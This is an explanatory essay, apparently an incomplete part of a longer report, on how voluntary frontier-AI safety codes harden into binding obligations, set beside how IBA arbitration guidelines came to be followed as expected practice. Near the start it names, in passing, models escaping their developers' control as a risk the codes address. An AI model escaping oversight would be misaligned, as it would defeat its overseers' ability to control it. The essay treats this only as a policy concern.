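# How voluntary AI codes of practice harden into binding obligations

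## Voluntary codes, soft law and what makes a rule binding

A code of practice sets out what its signatories or addressees should do, and they adopt it voluntarily. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have signed or published many such codes. Most deal with severe risks, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. None was a law when it appeared, but some have since acquired legal effects and others may.

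In international arbitration, companies and states take their disputes to private judges instead of national courts. Guidelines from the International Bar Association (IBA), a lawyers' organisation, have no legal force there, but parties and arbitrators have come to treat them much like rules. Whether AI codes will go the same way depends partly on what "binding" means, since people use the word in different senses.

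### Soft law

Legal scholars class codes of practice as soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* counts a wide range of AI documents as soft law, from the principles that the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) adopted in 2019 to technical standards for managing AI systems.

Pasqua's case for soft law is largely about speed. Legislatures are slow, while a guideline can be revised as the technology changes. Guidelines can also be used to try out an idea, such as a transparency requirement, before it becomes law. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that it is hard to write good rules in advance for poorly understood harms, and that a practice companies already follow is at least known to be workable.

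The weakness of voluntary codes is enforcement. Pasqua writes that compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and each firm's internal governance, and that a firm under enough commercial pressure may ignore the code. Wildeford treats that pressure as a prisoner's dilemma in which all developers are better off if all of them are careful, but each can get ahead by cutting corners while the others hold back. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason.

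The words "in themselves" matter in the definition because a code with no legal force of its own can still gain some from a contract, a judge, an insurer or a statute.

### The main frontier AI codes

- July 2023: the White House commitments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do.
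- September 2023 onwards: company safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
- May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East undertook to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce far enough.
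- July 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or GPAI code. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).
- September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) signed up to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
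- November 2026: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. A group of governments and companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside evaluation "where appropriate", and shared warnings of serious incidents.

Much of the later material grew out of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment, and then set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further precautions. The company explains how its precautions will keep the model below those thresholds and what it will do if the model reaches one. If no precaution is enough, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company had to publish a framework covering all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also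 reaffirmed a list of practices, from external testing to research on societal risks, that matches the 2023 White House list almost item for item.

That is a serious promise on its face, but the text gives companies wide discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. It may withhold details from the public where disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. It only has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models, so a company that allows no outside assessment can meet the commitment by saying so. No institution checks performance, and there is no penalty. However, a line at the end provides that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. This matters because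 a court or regulator can enforce a term only if it can recognise a breach, which it could not do with a vague promise to be responsible.

The frameworks that followed vary a good deal. All twelve in METR's December 2025 count had some form of deployment safeguard and some provision for accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and only eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had a procedure for updating the policy, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but also lets each company rewrite its own rules.

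The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host government's version, names the Seoul commitments among its foundations. The list of signers has changed between published copies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, as the Canadian copy leaves out "verification", which the Dutch and French copies include among the areas that need urgent results.

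The absentees matter more than the signers. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. Only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also in the Paris Call. The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The most important clause may prove to be the signers' commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. That wording adds nothing in a country without such standards, but it would make it hard for a signer to object once a government adopted some.

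### Hardening, and what only looks like it

Hardening is the process by which departing from a voluntary code comes to carry legal or contractual consequences. It is easily confused with compliance. Around the Paris summit of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 released safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own. Wildeford reasonably took this as a sign that the industry was taking its commitments seriously, but nobody's legal position had changed. If Meta had published nothing that week, it would have broken its word, but no regulator could have fined it for that.

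Not every binding rule on AI comes from a code. The US Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million for using a cloned voice of President Biden in robocalls to discourage voters in the New Hampshire primary. Wildeford notes that the commission relied on a 1991 statute about prerecorded calls. Congress wrote that statute decades before anyone drafted an AI code.

Some cases are harder to classify. Pasqua traces the AI Act's transparency and accountability requirements to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group produced in 2019, and presents this as soft law turning into hard law. That is partly right, but influencing a law's drafters is weaker than hardening, and the principles are so general that it would be difficult to name a particular departure from the guidelines that is now illegal because of them.

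Thresholds are easier to trace from voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's framework had them, and in Seoul sixteen companies promised to set them. Under the GPAI code, signatories define measurable "systemic risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, then required large developers to address thresholds in their published frameworks, and ignoring them now has more serious consequences. The concept is specific enough that it is hard to believe California's drafters came up with it independently, though the similarity doesn't prove that they worked from the Seoul text.

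### A scale of binding force

It is more useful to ask what happens to a developer that departs from a code, and who can make it happen, than to ask only whether the code is binding. The answers fall roughly into six steps.

1. Reputation only. The developer faces criticism, and may lose customers or staff, but nobody has a legal claim.
2. Expected practice. The law does not require the conduct, but a developer that leaves it out has to explain why.
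3. Weight as evidence. A court consults the code when it decides whether a developer met the standard of care, the level of precaution that negligence law requires of a reasonable person or firm. The developer can still argue that its own approach was reasonable.
4. Favourable treatment for those who comply. A statute or regulator rewards developers that follow the code. The reward may be a safe harbour, which protects them wholly or partly from liability, or a presumption of conformity, under which the authorities take them to comply with the law unless someone shows the contrary. A developer that departs loses the benefit without necessarily breaking any rule.
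5. Contractual duty. A contract makes the code one of its terms, often through incorporation by reference, which means naming an outside document instead of copying it out. The other party can then sue, cancel or refuse to pay, but strangers to the contract usually cannot.
6. Legal duty with a sanction. A public authority can penalise the departure itself.

Expected practice is the least familiar of these. As a small example, Pasqua notes that member states must submit periodic reports on how they are carrying out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A state that has done nothing must still report that, but it faces no sanction.

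A code's weight as evidence depends on how judges think about negligence. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. If developers consistently take a precaution against a recognised risk, and experts endorse it, the precaution can become industry best practice even though some firms still skip it. A plaintiff can then cite it against one of those firms, so a code can affect a company that never signed it.

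The order of the steps is only approximate. A contract worth billions can constrain a company more than a statute with a small fine, and a bad enough scandal can harm it more than either. The same document can also be on different steps in different places. For example, it could be a legal duty in California and a matter of reputation in a country with no AI statute.

A code can become law without passing through every intermediate stage. Wildeford describes a gradual path, modeled on aviation, in which individual company policies grow into joint commitments, the workable parts become best practice, and the government writes them into law if too few firms follow them or the practice proves insufficient. That process took decades in aviation. But safety frameworks went from an experiment at one company in September 2023 to a statutory duty in California in January 2026, and no court had to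 weigh one as evidence first.

Commitments can also become less binding. In 2018 Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it withdrew the pledge. Legal obligations can weaken too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to limit the states' power to regulate AI, and Congress could go further by pre-empting state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. If Congress pre-empted SB 53 without enacting something similar, a Californian developer's framework would immediately lose most of its binding force.

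### Where the labels mislead

Trump told reporters that the White House accord was "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more modestly called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A promise is morally binding in the sense that whoever makes it has a reason to keep it, but the scale measures what anyone can do about a breach, which in this case is very little. The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out, and it creates no regulatory requirements. It mentions that laws or regulations might follow, but for now it belongs under reputation only.

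The accord between the administration's AI task force and six companies could become expected practice without any change to its text, because it now has deadlines. The two sides agreed on the dates on 3 December 2026. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is still "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the deadlines make failure easy to see. In January any journalist can ask each company which auditor it hired, and a company with no answer will look odd if its five rivals have one.

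By contrast, the GPAI code's label makes it sound weaker than it is. The European Commission calls it a "voluntary tool", and no company has to sign. But the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them. Signers can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than non-signers, which must prove compliance some other way. This puts the code at the level of favourable treatment.

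One could object that the code is in effect a legal duty. If officials have one detailed account of what good compliance looks like, they will probably judge everyone else's evidence against it, and the alternative route will be available mostly in theory. The objection may be right, but that depends on how much harder the AI Office makes it for a company to show compliance another way. The code is voluntary in a meaningful sense if a non-signer can satisfy the office with a different but sound method, but not if non-signers always end up copying the code's measures.

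SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. This makes a formerly voluntary company policy legally binding, but the company still writes it. The legislature chose the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, and left most of the answers to the developer.

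A rule can be legally binding and still require very little. The frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025, just before the statute took effect, differ widely in what they require. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI's document outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A duty to comply with these frameworks could one day require Meta to stop developing a model, but it is hard to see how xAI could violate its wording. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to use wording like xAI's in their next drafts.

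## How arbitration's voluntary rules became expected practice

Arbitration codes disclaim any legal force, but arbitrators follow them closely. This is the opposite of a loosely worded framework backed by a statute. Most of the evidence comes from arbitration lawyers describing their own practice, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion, but court decisions from several countries support the same conclusion.

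### Private judges and the courts behind them

When companies from different countries sign a contract, neither usually wants to sue in the other's courts, so they agree to send any dispute to arbitration. Typically, each side picks one arbitrator, and the parties or those two arbitrators choose a third to preside over the three-person tribunal. Most arbitrators are practising lawyers, law professors or retired judges, and the popular ones sit in many cases. An institution such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris handles the money, confirms the arbitrators and rules on any complaint that one of them is biased. At the end, the tribunal issues an award, which courts in most countries will enforce.

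In most jurisdictions, courts do not review an arbitral award on its merits (Iraqi, 2025, *Do We Need More Soft Law Instruments to Govern International Arbitration?*), so a judge who thinks the tribunal misread the contract has to leave the award alone. Courts annul awards, or refuse to enforce them, mainly for procedural faults. The losing side typically complains that the tribunal departed from what the parties had agreed or denied it a fair hearing. It can also argue that an arbitrator was not impartial.

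An award is most vulnerable on procedure, yet arbitration statutes leave most of the procedure open. Kaufmann-Kohler (2010), in *Soft Law in International Arbitration*, explains that national laws let the parties design their own procedure and give the arbitrators sweeping powers if the parties don't. For a long time, lawyers followed the habits of their home courts. American lawyers expected to demand large quantities of the other side's documents before the hearing, while lawyers from civil law countries, which follow the continental European tradition, expected to hand over very little. According to von Wobeser (2024), in *A changing arbitration world and the IBA role*, this caused trouble as disputes between the two traditions multiplied and each side wanted the procedure it knew.

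### Three IBA codes and a rival

The IBA issued its first rules on evidence in 1983 and replaced them in 1999 with the Rules on the Taking of Evidence. A working group of arbitration specialists drafted the 1999 text and consulted arbitral institutions about it. Governments had no input, according to Kaufmann-Kohler. A 2010 revision made clear that the Rules also cover disputes between investors and states, and a 2020 revision added provisions for remote hearings, which the pandemic had made common.

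On most points the drafters compromised between legal traditions. A party can ask for the other side's documents, which civil law courts allow only in narrow cases, but it cannot make the broad searches American litigators are used to. Each side may bring its own experts, as in common law courts (those in the English tradition), and the tribunal may also appoint one, as a civil law judge would. Some specialists already worked this way in 1999, but Kaufmann-Kohler thinks many users of arbitration, accustomed to their national procedures, would not have recognised the rules then.

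The International Bar Association (IBA) issued its Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in 2004 and revised them in 2014 and 2024. They cover an arbitrator's links to the parties and their lawyers. The drafters collected reports on national standards of impartiality, extracted the principles these had in common, and illustrated them with colour-coded lists of situations. The red list covers the most serious conflicts, including some so grave that the arbitrator must refuse the appointment even if both sides consent. Arbitrators should disclose situations on the orange list but need not disclose those on the green list. The principles mostly summarise existing law, but the lists go further. The 2024 text, reproduced in Aceris Law's *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024), describes the guidelines as "not legal provisions" and gives way to national law and to any binding rules the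 parties have chosen.

In 2013 the IBA added Guidelines on Party Representation, which cover the conduct of lawyers who appear before a tribunal, including private contact with arbitrators and the preparation of witnesses.

The Prague Rules of 2018 are a rival to the IBA Rules on Evidence. Their drafters, mainly from civil law countries, thought the IBA Rules too close to American and English litigation. The Prague Rules encourage the tribunal to take a more active part in establishing the facts and generally to avoid document production altogether. The main surveys of arbitration practice predate the Prague Rules, so they can't show how many tribunals have adopted them. The Prague Rules do show that a group that dislikes a voluntary code can write another one.

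### One dispute under the Rules on Evidence

Suppose a Chilean mining company buys an ore-crushing plant from a German manufacturer, and the plant never reaches the promised output. The contract provides for ICC arbitration in Geneva and does not mention the IBA.

The buyer's lawyers, from New York, propose that the tribunal use the Rules on Evidence. The seller's lawyers would prefer less disclosure and could object. But without agreed rules, the three arbitrators can order more or less what they like, and the seller doesn't know what that would be. The Rules are a familiar compromise and look safer, so the seller accepts them and argues about the wording.

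The tribunal's first procedural order, which sets the ground rules for the case, determines how far the IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence apply. If the order adopts the Rules outright, then under Article 1 (IBA, 2020) "the Rules shall govern the taking of evidence", except where a particular provision conflicts with a superior rule. The Rules then have roughly the force of a contractual duty. If the order only allows the tribunal to seek guidance from the Rules, they remain expected practice. Kaufmann-Kohler has seen many orders of this softer kind, and others that restate the Rules' main provisions in similar terms. The restated provisions govern the evidence as part of the tribunal's own order.

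Some months later the buyer asks for all documents about the plant's performance. The tribunal finds the request too broad, because Article 3 requires a request to describe the documents in sufficient detail and to show that they are "relevant to the case and material to its outcome". The buyer then asks for the test reports that the seller's engineers wrote in the six months before delivery. The seller objects that two of the reports are confidential advice to its lawyers and that finding the rest would cost too much. Article 9 allows a tribunal to exclude documents for legal privilege or because the burden of producing them would be out of proportion. The tribunal lets the seller withhold the two privileged reports and orders it to produce the others. In *How evidence is best presented in international arbitration*, Seo (2019) recorded a panel of practitioners' view that the proportionality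 test can be a very powerful tool for a tribunal.

The seller might still refuse to hand over the reports. The arbitrators can't force it to do so themselves, but they can infer that the missing reports were bad for the seller and make it pay more of the costs, both within the case and without a court.

If the tribunal finds for the buyer and the seller asks the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's supreme court, to annul the award on the ground that the arbitrators misapplied Article 3, the seller will almost certainly lose. Disputes about evidence usually reach courts as complaints about due process, and Kaufmann-Kohler, citing Swiss decisions from 2004 and 2007, writes that the way arbitrators use or ignore the Rules can hardly breach a fundamental principle of procedure. The seller would have the best chance if an order had made the Rules binding and the case were in a country where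 courts annul awards for departing from the agreed procedure. The risk of annulment is probably one reason tribunals like the softer wording.

### How often tribunals use the codes

The largest study is the *Report on the Reception of the IBA Arbitration Soft Law Products* by the IBA (2016). A subcommittee sent a 35-question survey and received 845 usable responses from lawyers, arbitrators, institutions, companies and academics. It also collected 55 country reports on local cases and legal writing. For most questions, respondents counted the arbitrations they knew of that fitted a description, such as those in which someone had cited the Rules on Evidence.

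Respondents said the Rules were referred to in 48% of the arbitrations they knew of. The figure was above half in every region except Latin America (30%) and Africa (25%). Where the Rules came up, about 80% of tribunals treated them as non-binding guidelines and the rest treated them as binding. Tribunals that treated them as guidelines still followed them more than 90% of the time. So the Rules bound the tribunal in about a tenth of all the arbitrations, and in roughly another third the tribunal followed them without having to.

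The study found that 67% of the decisions on conflicts of interest referred to the Conflicts Guidelines. Von Wobeser reports that decision-makers followed the Guidelines in 69% of the decisions that cited them. This is impressive for a text with no legal force, but it means that decision-makers both cited and followed the Guidelines in slightly less than half of all conflict decisions. In the foreword to the latest edition, the IBA (2024) writes that practitioners apply the Guidelines "as a default". The IBA's own figures support only the weaker claim that decision-makers usually look at them first.

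Self-selection is the main problem with the study. The IBA was asking about its own codes, and a lawyer who answers 35 questions about them probably uses them. The IBA acknowledges several other weaknesses. Different respondents could count the same arbitration. Fourteen jurisdictions sent one usable response each, and three countries supplied 78% of the Latin American cases on conflicts. The subcommittee set aside as unusable 153 of the 813 answers about how often the Rules on Evidence came up. The national reporters could do little to check the answers, since most awards and procedural orders stay confidential.

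A 2013 survey by Queen Mary University of London gave similar results. It put the use of the Rules at 60% of arbitrations, with 53% using them as guidelines and 7% as binding rules. Its respondents were also volunteers from the arbitration field, so the two surveys may share a bias, but enthusiasm for the Rules would not easily explain the low share of binding use. Queen Mary's 2015 survey, run with the law firm White & Case, covered opinions rather than use. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Role of the IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest*, 69% of respondents rated the Rules on Evidence effective and 60% said the same of the Conflicts Guidelines.

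Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Results of the Survey on the Use of Soft Law Instruments* reports a much smaller poll from early 2014, which drew 63 responses from the blog's readers, most of them under 40. About 73% said they always or regularly used the Rules on Evidence (the post rounds this up to 80%, but its figures don't add up to that), compared with 44% for the Conflicts Guidelines. The regional results are nearly worthless because they seem to rest on very few people. The percentages for Western Europe are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests a dozen respondents.

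The ICC's records are better evidence in one respect, because they don't depend on who answered a questionnaire. Between 2004 and 2009, the ICC's secretariat referred to at least one article of the Conflicts Guidelines in 106 of 187 disputes (57%) over an arbitrator's appointment or removal. In a later count of challenges filed between 2012 and 2015, references appeared in only 28.4%. The two counts cover different sets of decisions, so the fall may not be real, but it doesn't fit the view that the Guidelines' influence has only grown. The ICC insists that its secretariat mentions the Guidelines for information and that its court does not apply them.

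All these figures are at least ten years old. The IBA has been working on an update to its 2016 report, and survey answers were due by 25 October 2025, according to a notice from the German arbitration institute, DIS's *Survey* (2025). The August 2026 issue of the IBA's *Arbitration Committee Newsletter* (2026) describes the committee's current projects but mentions no results. It also announces a conference in April 2027 on whether the importance of soft law is moderate, declining or strong. Recent evidence is anecdotal. At a panel in July 2026, for instance, Caitlin Walczyk of White & Case said that tribunals rarely depart from the Rules on Evidence, according to SCC Online's *Soft law, UNCITRAL Model Law and arbitration-friendly courts take centre stage* (2026).

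### Why arbitrators comply

In the best-known explanation, Kaufmann-Kohler suggests that people may feel bound by norms that no state will enforce, or may follow them for reasons that psychologists could explain better than lawyers, such as respect for whoever wrote the norm, convenience, a wish for predictability, conformism, the desire to belong to a group and the fear of being named and shamed.

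Most of these reasons depend on a group, and arbitration has what Kaufmann-Kohler calls an epistemic community, meaning people who share an interest and an expertise. People from institutions, law firms and universities meet constantly and shape one another's views about good practice. They write the codes, cite them as counsel and apply them as arbitrators, and often one person does all three. So when an arbitrator ignores the Conflicts Guidelines, the people who make future appointments see it.

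Writing the norms down also adds to their force, although in principle a good practice should carry the same weight uncodified. A code is easier to find, understand and apply than a scattered custom, and people tend to take the easier course. A tribunal that has to settle a dispute over documents quickly can turn to Article 3 of the Rules. To rely on general international practice, it would first have to work out what that practice was.

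The theory's weak point, which Kaufmann-Kohler partly concedes, is that much of the influence is invisible. Nobody can prove that an arbitrator disclosed an old client because of the Guidelines rather than out of ordinary caution. Kaufmann-Kohler's strongest claim, that no reasonable arbitrator would decide a difficult disclosure question without consulting the Guidelines, rests on what practitioners know, not on data. Iraqi points out that tribunals also do not always say whether they relied on a code or reached the same answer independently.

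Another possible explanation is that arbitrators treat the codes as binding to protect their awards from annulment by the courts, and Iraqi thinks that some do. But if this were the main reason, tribunals should follow the Conflicts Guidelines more faithfully than the Rules on Evidence, because courts take an interest in conflicts and hardly ever in document requests. The IBA's figures show the opposite, with 69% for the Guidelines and over 90% for the Rules. The comparison is imperfect, because the Rules leave tribunals so much discretion that they are difficult not to follow, whereas the Guidelines' red list can require a particular result. Even so, arbitrators evidently don't need much of a legal threat to follow a code. They may also overestimate the threat that exists. Practitioners use the term "due process paranoia" for the reluctance to act firmly for fear that a court will undo the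 award.

### What courts do with the Conflicts Guidelines

Judges soon began citing the Conflicts Guidelines. In 2006, two years after the first edition, a federal court in New York cited them when it threw out an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed contracts worth over $274,770 with a company on one side of the dispute. The court also relied on the parties' agreement about disclosure and on an American code of ethics. In 2007 a federal appeals court in California quoted the Guidelines for the principle that an arbitrator has to look for conflicts and cannot plead ignorance. It added that they had no force of law and merely reinforced a conclusion it drew from earlier cases. The same year an appeal court in Brussels used them in an arbitrator's favour, because under the Guidelines failing to disclose a link does not automatically disqualify an arbitrator.

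The Swiss Federal Tribunal went further in March 2008, in a case where the parties had not referred to the Guidelines. In Kaufmann-Kohler's translation, the judges held that the Guidelines "do not have the force of law" but called them "a valuable tool" that would help to unify standards and would undoubtedly influence institutions and courts. Swiss law requires arbitrators to be independent but doesn't define this in much detail, so the judges use the Guidelines' long list of situations to help them apply the law.

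More recently, Colombia's Supreme Court had to decide whether to enforce an ICC award in favour of the drinks company Tampico. The losing company argued that Tampico's arbitrator had failed to disclose a professional connection with Tampico's lawyer. The court accepted that this might offend Colombian public policy, but held that it had to apply international public policy, which it looked for in the 2014 Guidelines. As evidence that the Guidelines reflected international usage, it cited the ICC's count of mentions in 106 of 187 cases. The ICC had expressly said that it was not applying the Guidelines in those cases, but Kluwer Arbitration Blog points out that the frequency of the mentions persuaded the court anyway. A code can apparently gain authority just because a respected body keeps mentioning it, even if that body denies being bound by it.

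The main counterexample is the English High Court's decision in *W Limited v. M SDN BHD* (2016). The sole arbitrator was a partner in a Canadian law firm but worked almost as an independent practitioner and used the firm mainly for secretarial and administrative help. After the appointment, one of the firm's regular clients became an affiliate of the defendant through a takeover. The firm's conflict check missed this and nobody told the arbitrator. The claimant found out after losing and asked the court to set aside two awards.

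The claimant had a strong case on paper. Paragraph 1.4 of the red list covers an arbitrator whose firm regularly advises an affiliate of a party and earns significant income from doing so, and the parties cannot waive this kind of conflict. Mr Justice Knowles had no doubt that the facts fitted. He noted that they would not have fitted before 2014, when the IBA added the words "or his or her firm".

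Knowles nevertheless upheld the awards. The test in English law is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, and he thought such an observer would not, given how the arbitrator worked and that the arbitrator hadn't known of the connection. He wrote that the 2014 Guidelines had "weaknesses", and objected in particular to the idea that doubts about impartiality necessarily exist in every situation on the list. He thought a situation like this one called for a judgment on the facts. According to the law firm HFW, the ruling went against the trend in other courts and caused controversy among arbitration lawyers.

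The case shows that the Guidelines do not bind an English court, but they still worked as expected practice. Knowles praised their contribution to arbitration and gave reasons for departing from them, even though the claimant could not have forced him to apply them. He explained that the arbitration was international and that the court's role had "an international dimension".

At least one treaty, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU (CETA), makes the Conflicts Guidelines mandatory. Article 8.30 requires members of its investment tribunals to comply with them or with any supplementary rules that the treaty bodies adopt. That part of the agreement takes effect only when every EU member state has ratified it. Another nonbinding text has become law much more widely. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, published a Model Law on arbitration in 1985, and 62 states had passed statutes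 based on it by 2010. But its success is less surprising than that of a code from a lawyers' association, because governments sit on UNCITRAL and a model law is meant to be enacted.

### The code that lawyers resisted

The Party Representation Guidelines had the same publisher as the other two codes and addressed a real problem. In *Reflections on the IBA Guidelines on Party Representation in International Arbitration*, Friedman (2023), who co-chaired the IBA committee shortly before the guidelines were adopted, imagines an arbitration in London between Spanish and Japanese companies, with lawyers from Peru, France and Australia. Existing procedural rules did not settle whether one of these lawyers could prepare a witness for the hearing. A task force of 23 lawyers spent several years on the guidelines and consulted the public.

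The IBA Guidelines on Party Representation had a much harder reception. Some English lawyers objected to Guideline 24, which allows a lawyer to meet witnesses and prepare their testimony, because English professional rules forbid coaching. Others found Guideline 12 too American because it calls for lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents that may become relevant. Friedman replies that much of the criticism was a misunderstanding. The guidelines give way to mandatory professional rules, and in Friedman's account they apply only if the participants agree to them. But McNair International's *IBA Guidelines on Party Representation Published* notes that a tribunal may also apply them at its own discretion after consulting the parties, so lawyers had some reason to fear being held to them without having agreed.

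In the 2014 Kluwer poll, 49.2% of the 63 respondents had never used these guidelines, compared with 19% for the Conflicts Guidelines and 4.8% for the Rules on Evidence. Low use was to be expected less than a year after publication, and the blog described the result as promising. But only about nine respondents used them always or regularly. Two years later, the IBA's larger study still ranked them behind the other two codes. The April 2026 issue of the IBA's *Arbitration Committee Newsletter* announces a consultation on a revised version during the year.

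The best explanation is probably that lawyers already had rules of conduct from their home bar associations, which can end their careers. The gap Friedman describes came from conflicts between national rules, and no individual lawyer felt a lack of rules. What the rules cover also matters. The Kluwer post suggests that practitioners see evidence as a technical question on which they can compromise, while conflicts of interest involve ethics and culture. Lawyers' conduct involves both even more.

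### Who made these rules?

Any code written by insiders raises the question of who authorised them to write it. Kiršis (2025), in *Proliferation of Soft Law Instruments in International Arbitration*, quotes a critic who points out that the committees behind such guidelines "are not legislators". Others see soft law as a way for an elite of arbitrators to keep control of the field. Kaufmann-Kohler finds this view excessive but doesn't dismiss it, because the people who draft the codes exercise power without the transparency and accountability that national law would require of a public body.

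The usual defence of these rules is that parties consent to them, for example by writing the Rules on Evidence into their contract. Kiršis argues that a rule's legitimacy depends on how it comes to apply in a case, not on who drafted it. This defence seems right for two large companies with good lawyers, but it is less convincing when a tribunal adopts the code on its own initiative, or when a party agrees because refusing would look odd. It fails for people who had little choice about arbitration, such as consumers, employees and athletes. They are not part of the community that writes the norms, and Kaufmann-Kohler concludes that legislation has to protect them.

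A different complaint is that the codes are too weak. In *Soft law, soft behaviour and hard truths*, a speech published by the IBA itself, Rajah (2026) told arbitration lawyers that the IBA Guidelines have undeniable influence, "but influence is not enforcement". Sanctions for misconduct are rare, and an arbitrator who hides a conflict in a case at one institution may face no consequences at another. Rajah wants the leading institutions to recognise each other's disciplinary decisions, so that a serious breach has consequences everywhere. This complaint and the view that arbitrators hardly dare to ignore the codes can both be true. The codes work well on people who care about their standing with colleagues and whose departures from the codes are visible, but they do much less to restrain someone who conceals a conflict or is so much in demand that colleagues' disapproval does them no harm.

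### Conditions for success

Five conditions seem to explain why the Rules on Evidence and the Conflicts Guidelines became expected practice. This list is an untested interpretation of the history, because a handful of codes is too few to separate the causes properly.

Arbitrators and institutions apply the codes in case after case, so they gain from having a settled answer and a reputation for using it. A company may see only one large arbitration in a decade and has no reason to care about the IBA's standing. The decision-makers' repeat involvement is probably the most important condition, since nearly all the motives on Kaufmann-Kohler's list depend on it.

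The codes fill a gap in the formal rules. The IBA found some direct support for this. When respondents explained why nobody had cited the Rules on Evidence in a case, they said either that local or institutional rules already covered the subject or that people hadn't heard of the Rules. The English ruling also fits this explanation, because Knowles had a well-developed test for bias in English law and didn't need the red list. The resistance of lawyers who already answered to a bar association fits it as well.

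The drafters based the Conflicts Guidelines on national standards and the Rules on Evidence on what some international tribunals were already doing, and they added a moderate amount of new material. Kaufmann-Kohler considers this mixture one of the main reasons for the codes' success. Knowles balked at one of the newer additions, the extension of paragraph 1.4 to an arbitrator's firm. Its newness may have contributed to his reaction, though a single case can't establish much.

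Arbitrators can comply with little effort or expense. An arbitrator can disclose a past client in a short letter, and disclosing too much usually causes less trouble than a challenge after the award. Document production is expensive for the parties, but the tribunal that adopts the Rules does not pay for it, and the proportionality test lets it limit the cost. The complaints about the Party Representation Guidelines came from lawyers who thought they would have to give something up.

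Institutions adopted the codes or at least kept mentioning them. The Colombian court relied on the ICC's references as proof of international usage, although the ICC had not committed itself to anything. The IBA also continues to work on adoption by reviewing its codes about every ten years and running classes on them. Sessions on the Conflicts Guidelines are planned for the autumn of 2026 in Tashkent, Almaty and Bishkek, and then in Ethiopia and Nigeria. The IBA published its first rules on evidence in 1983, but Kaufmann-Kohler could not describe their successors as standard practice until 2010.

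## When a law or contract adopts a code by reference

The IBA's codes gained most of their authority from habit. A code can also gain legal force in a single step, when a law, contract or order names it as part of its own terms. This is called incorporation by reference. The code's text stays the same, and its new force comes entirely from the document that incorporates it, so it binds only the people that document covers, and only while that document is in force.

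A contract is the simplest instrument for adopting a code by reference. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system can require the vendor to follow a named code. A procedural order that adopts the IBA Rules on Evidence works in much the same way between the parties to an arbitration.

A procurement condition is a contract term that a government sets for everyone who wants to sell to it. Sellers have little room to negotiate, and they often have to pass the term on to their subcontractors. But a company that dislikes the condition can choose not to sell to the government.

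When a statute requires companies to follow a code, they cannot opt out. A statutory safe harbour is less strict, because companies may ignore the code if they are willing to go without the legal protection.

### Fixed and moving references

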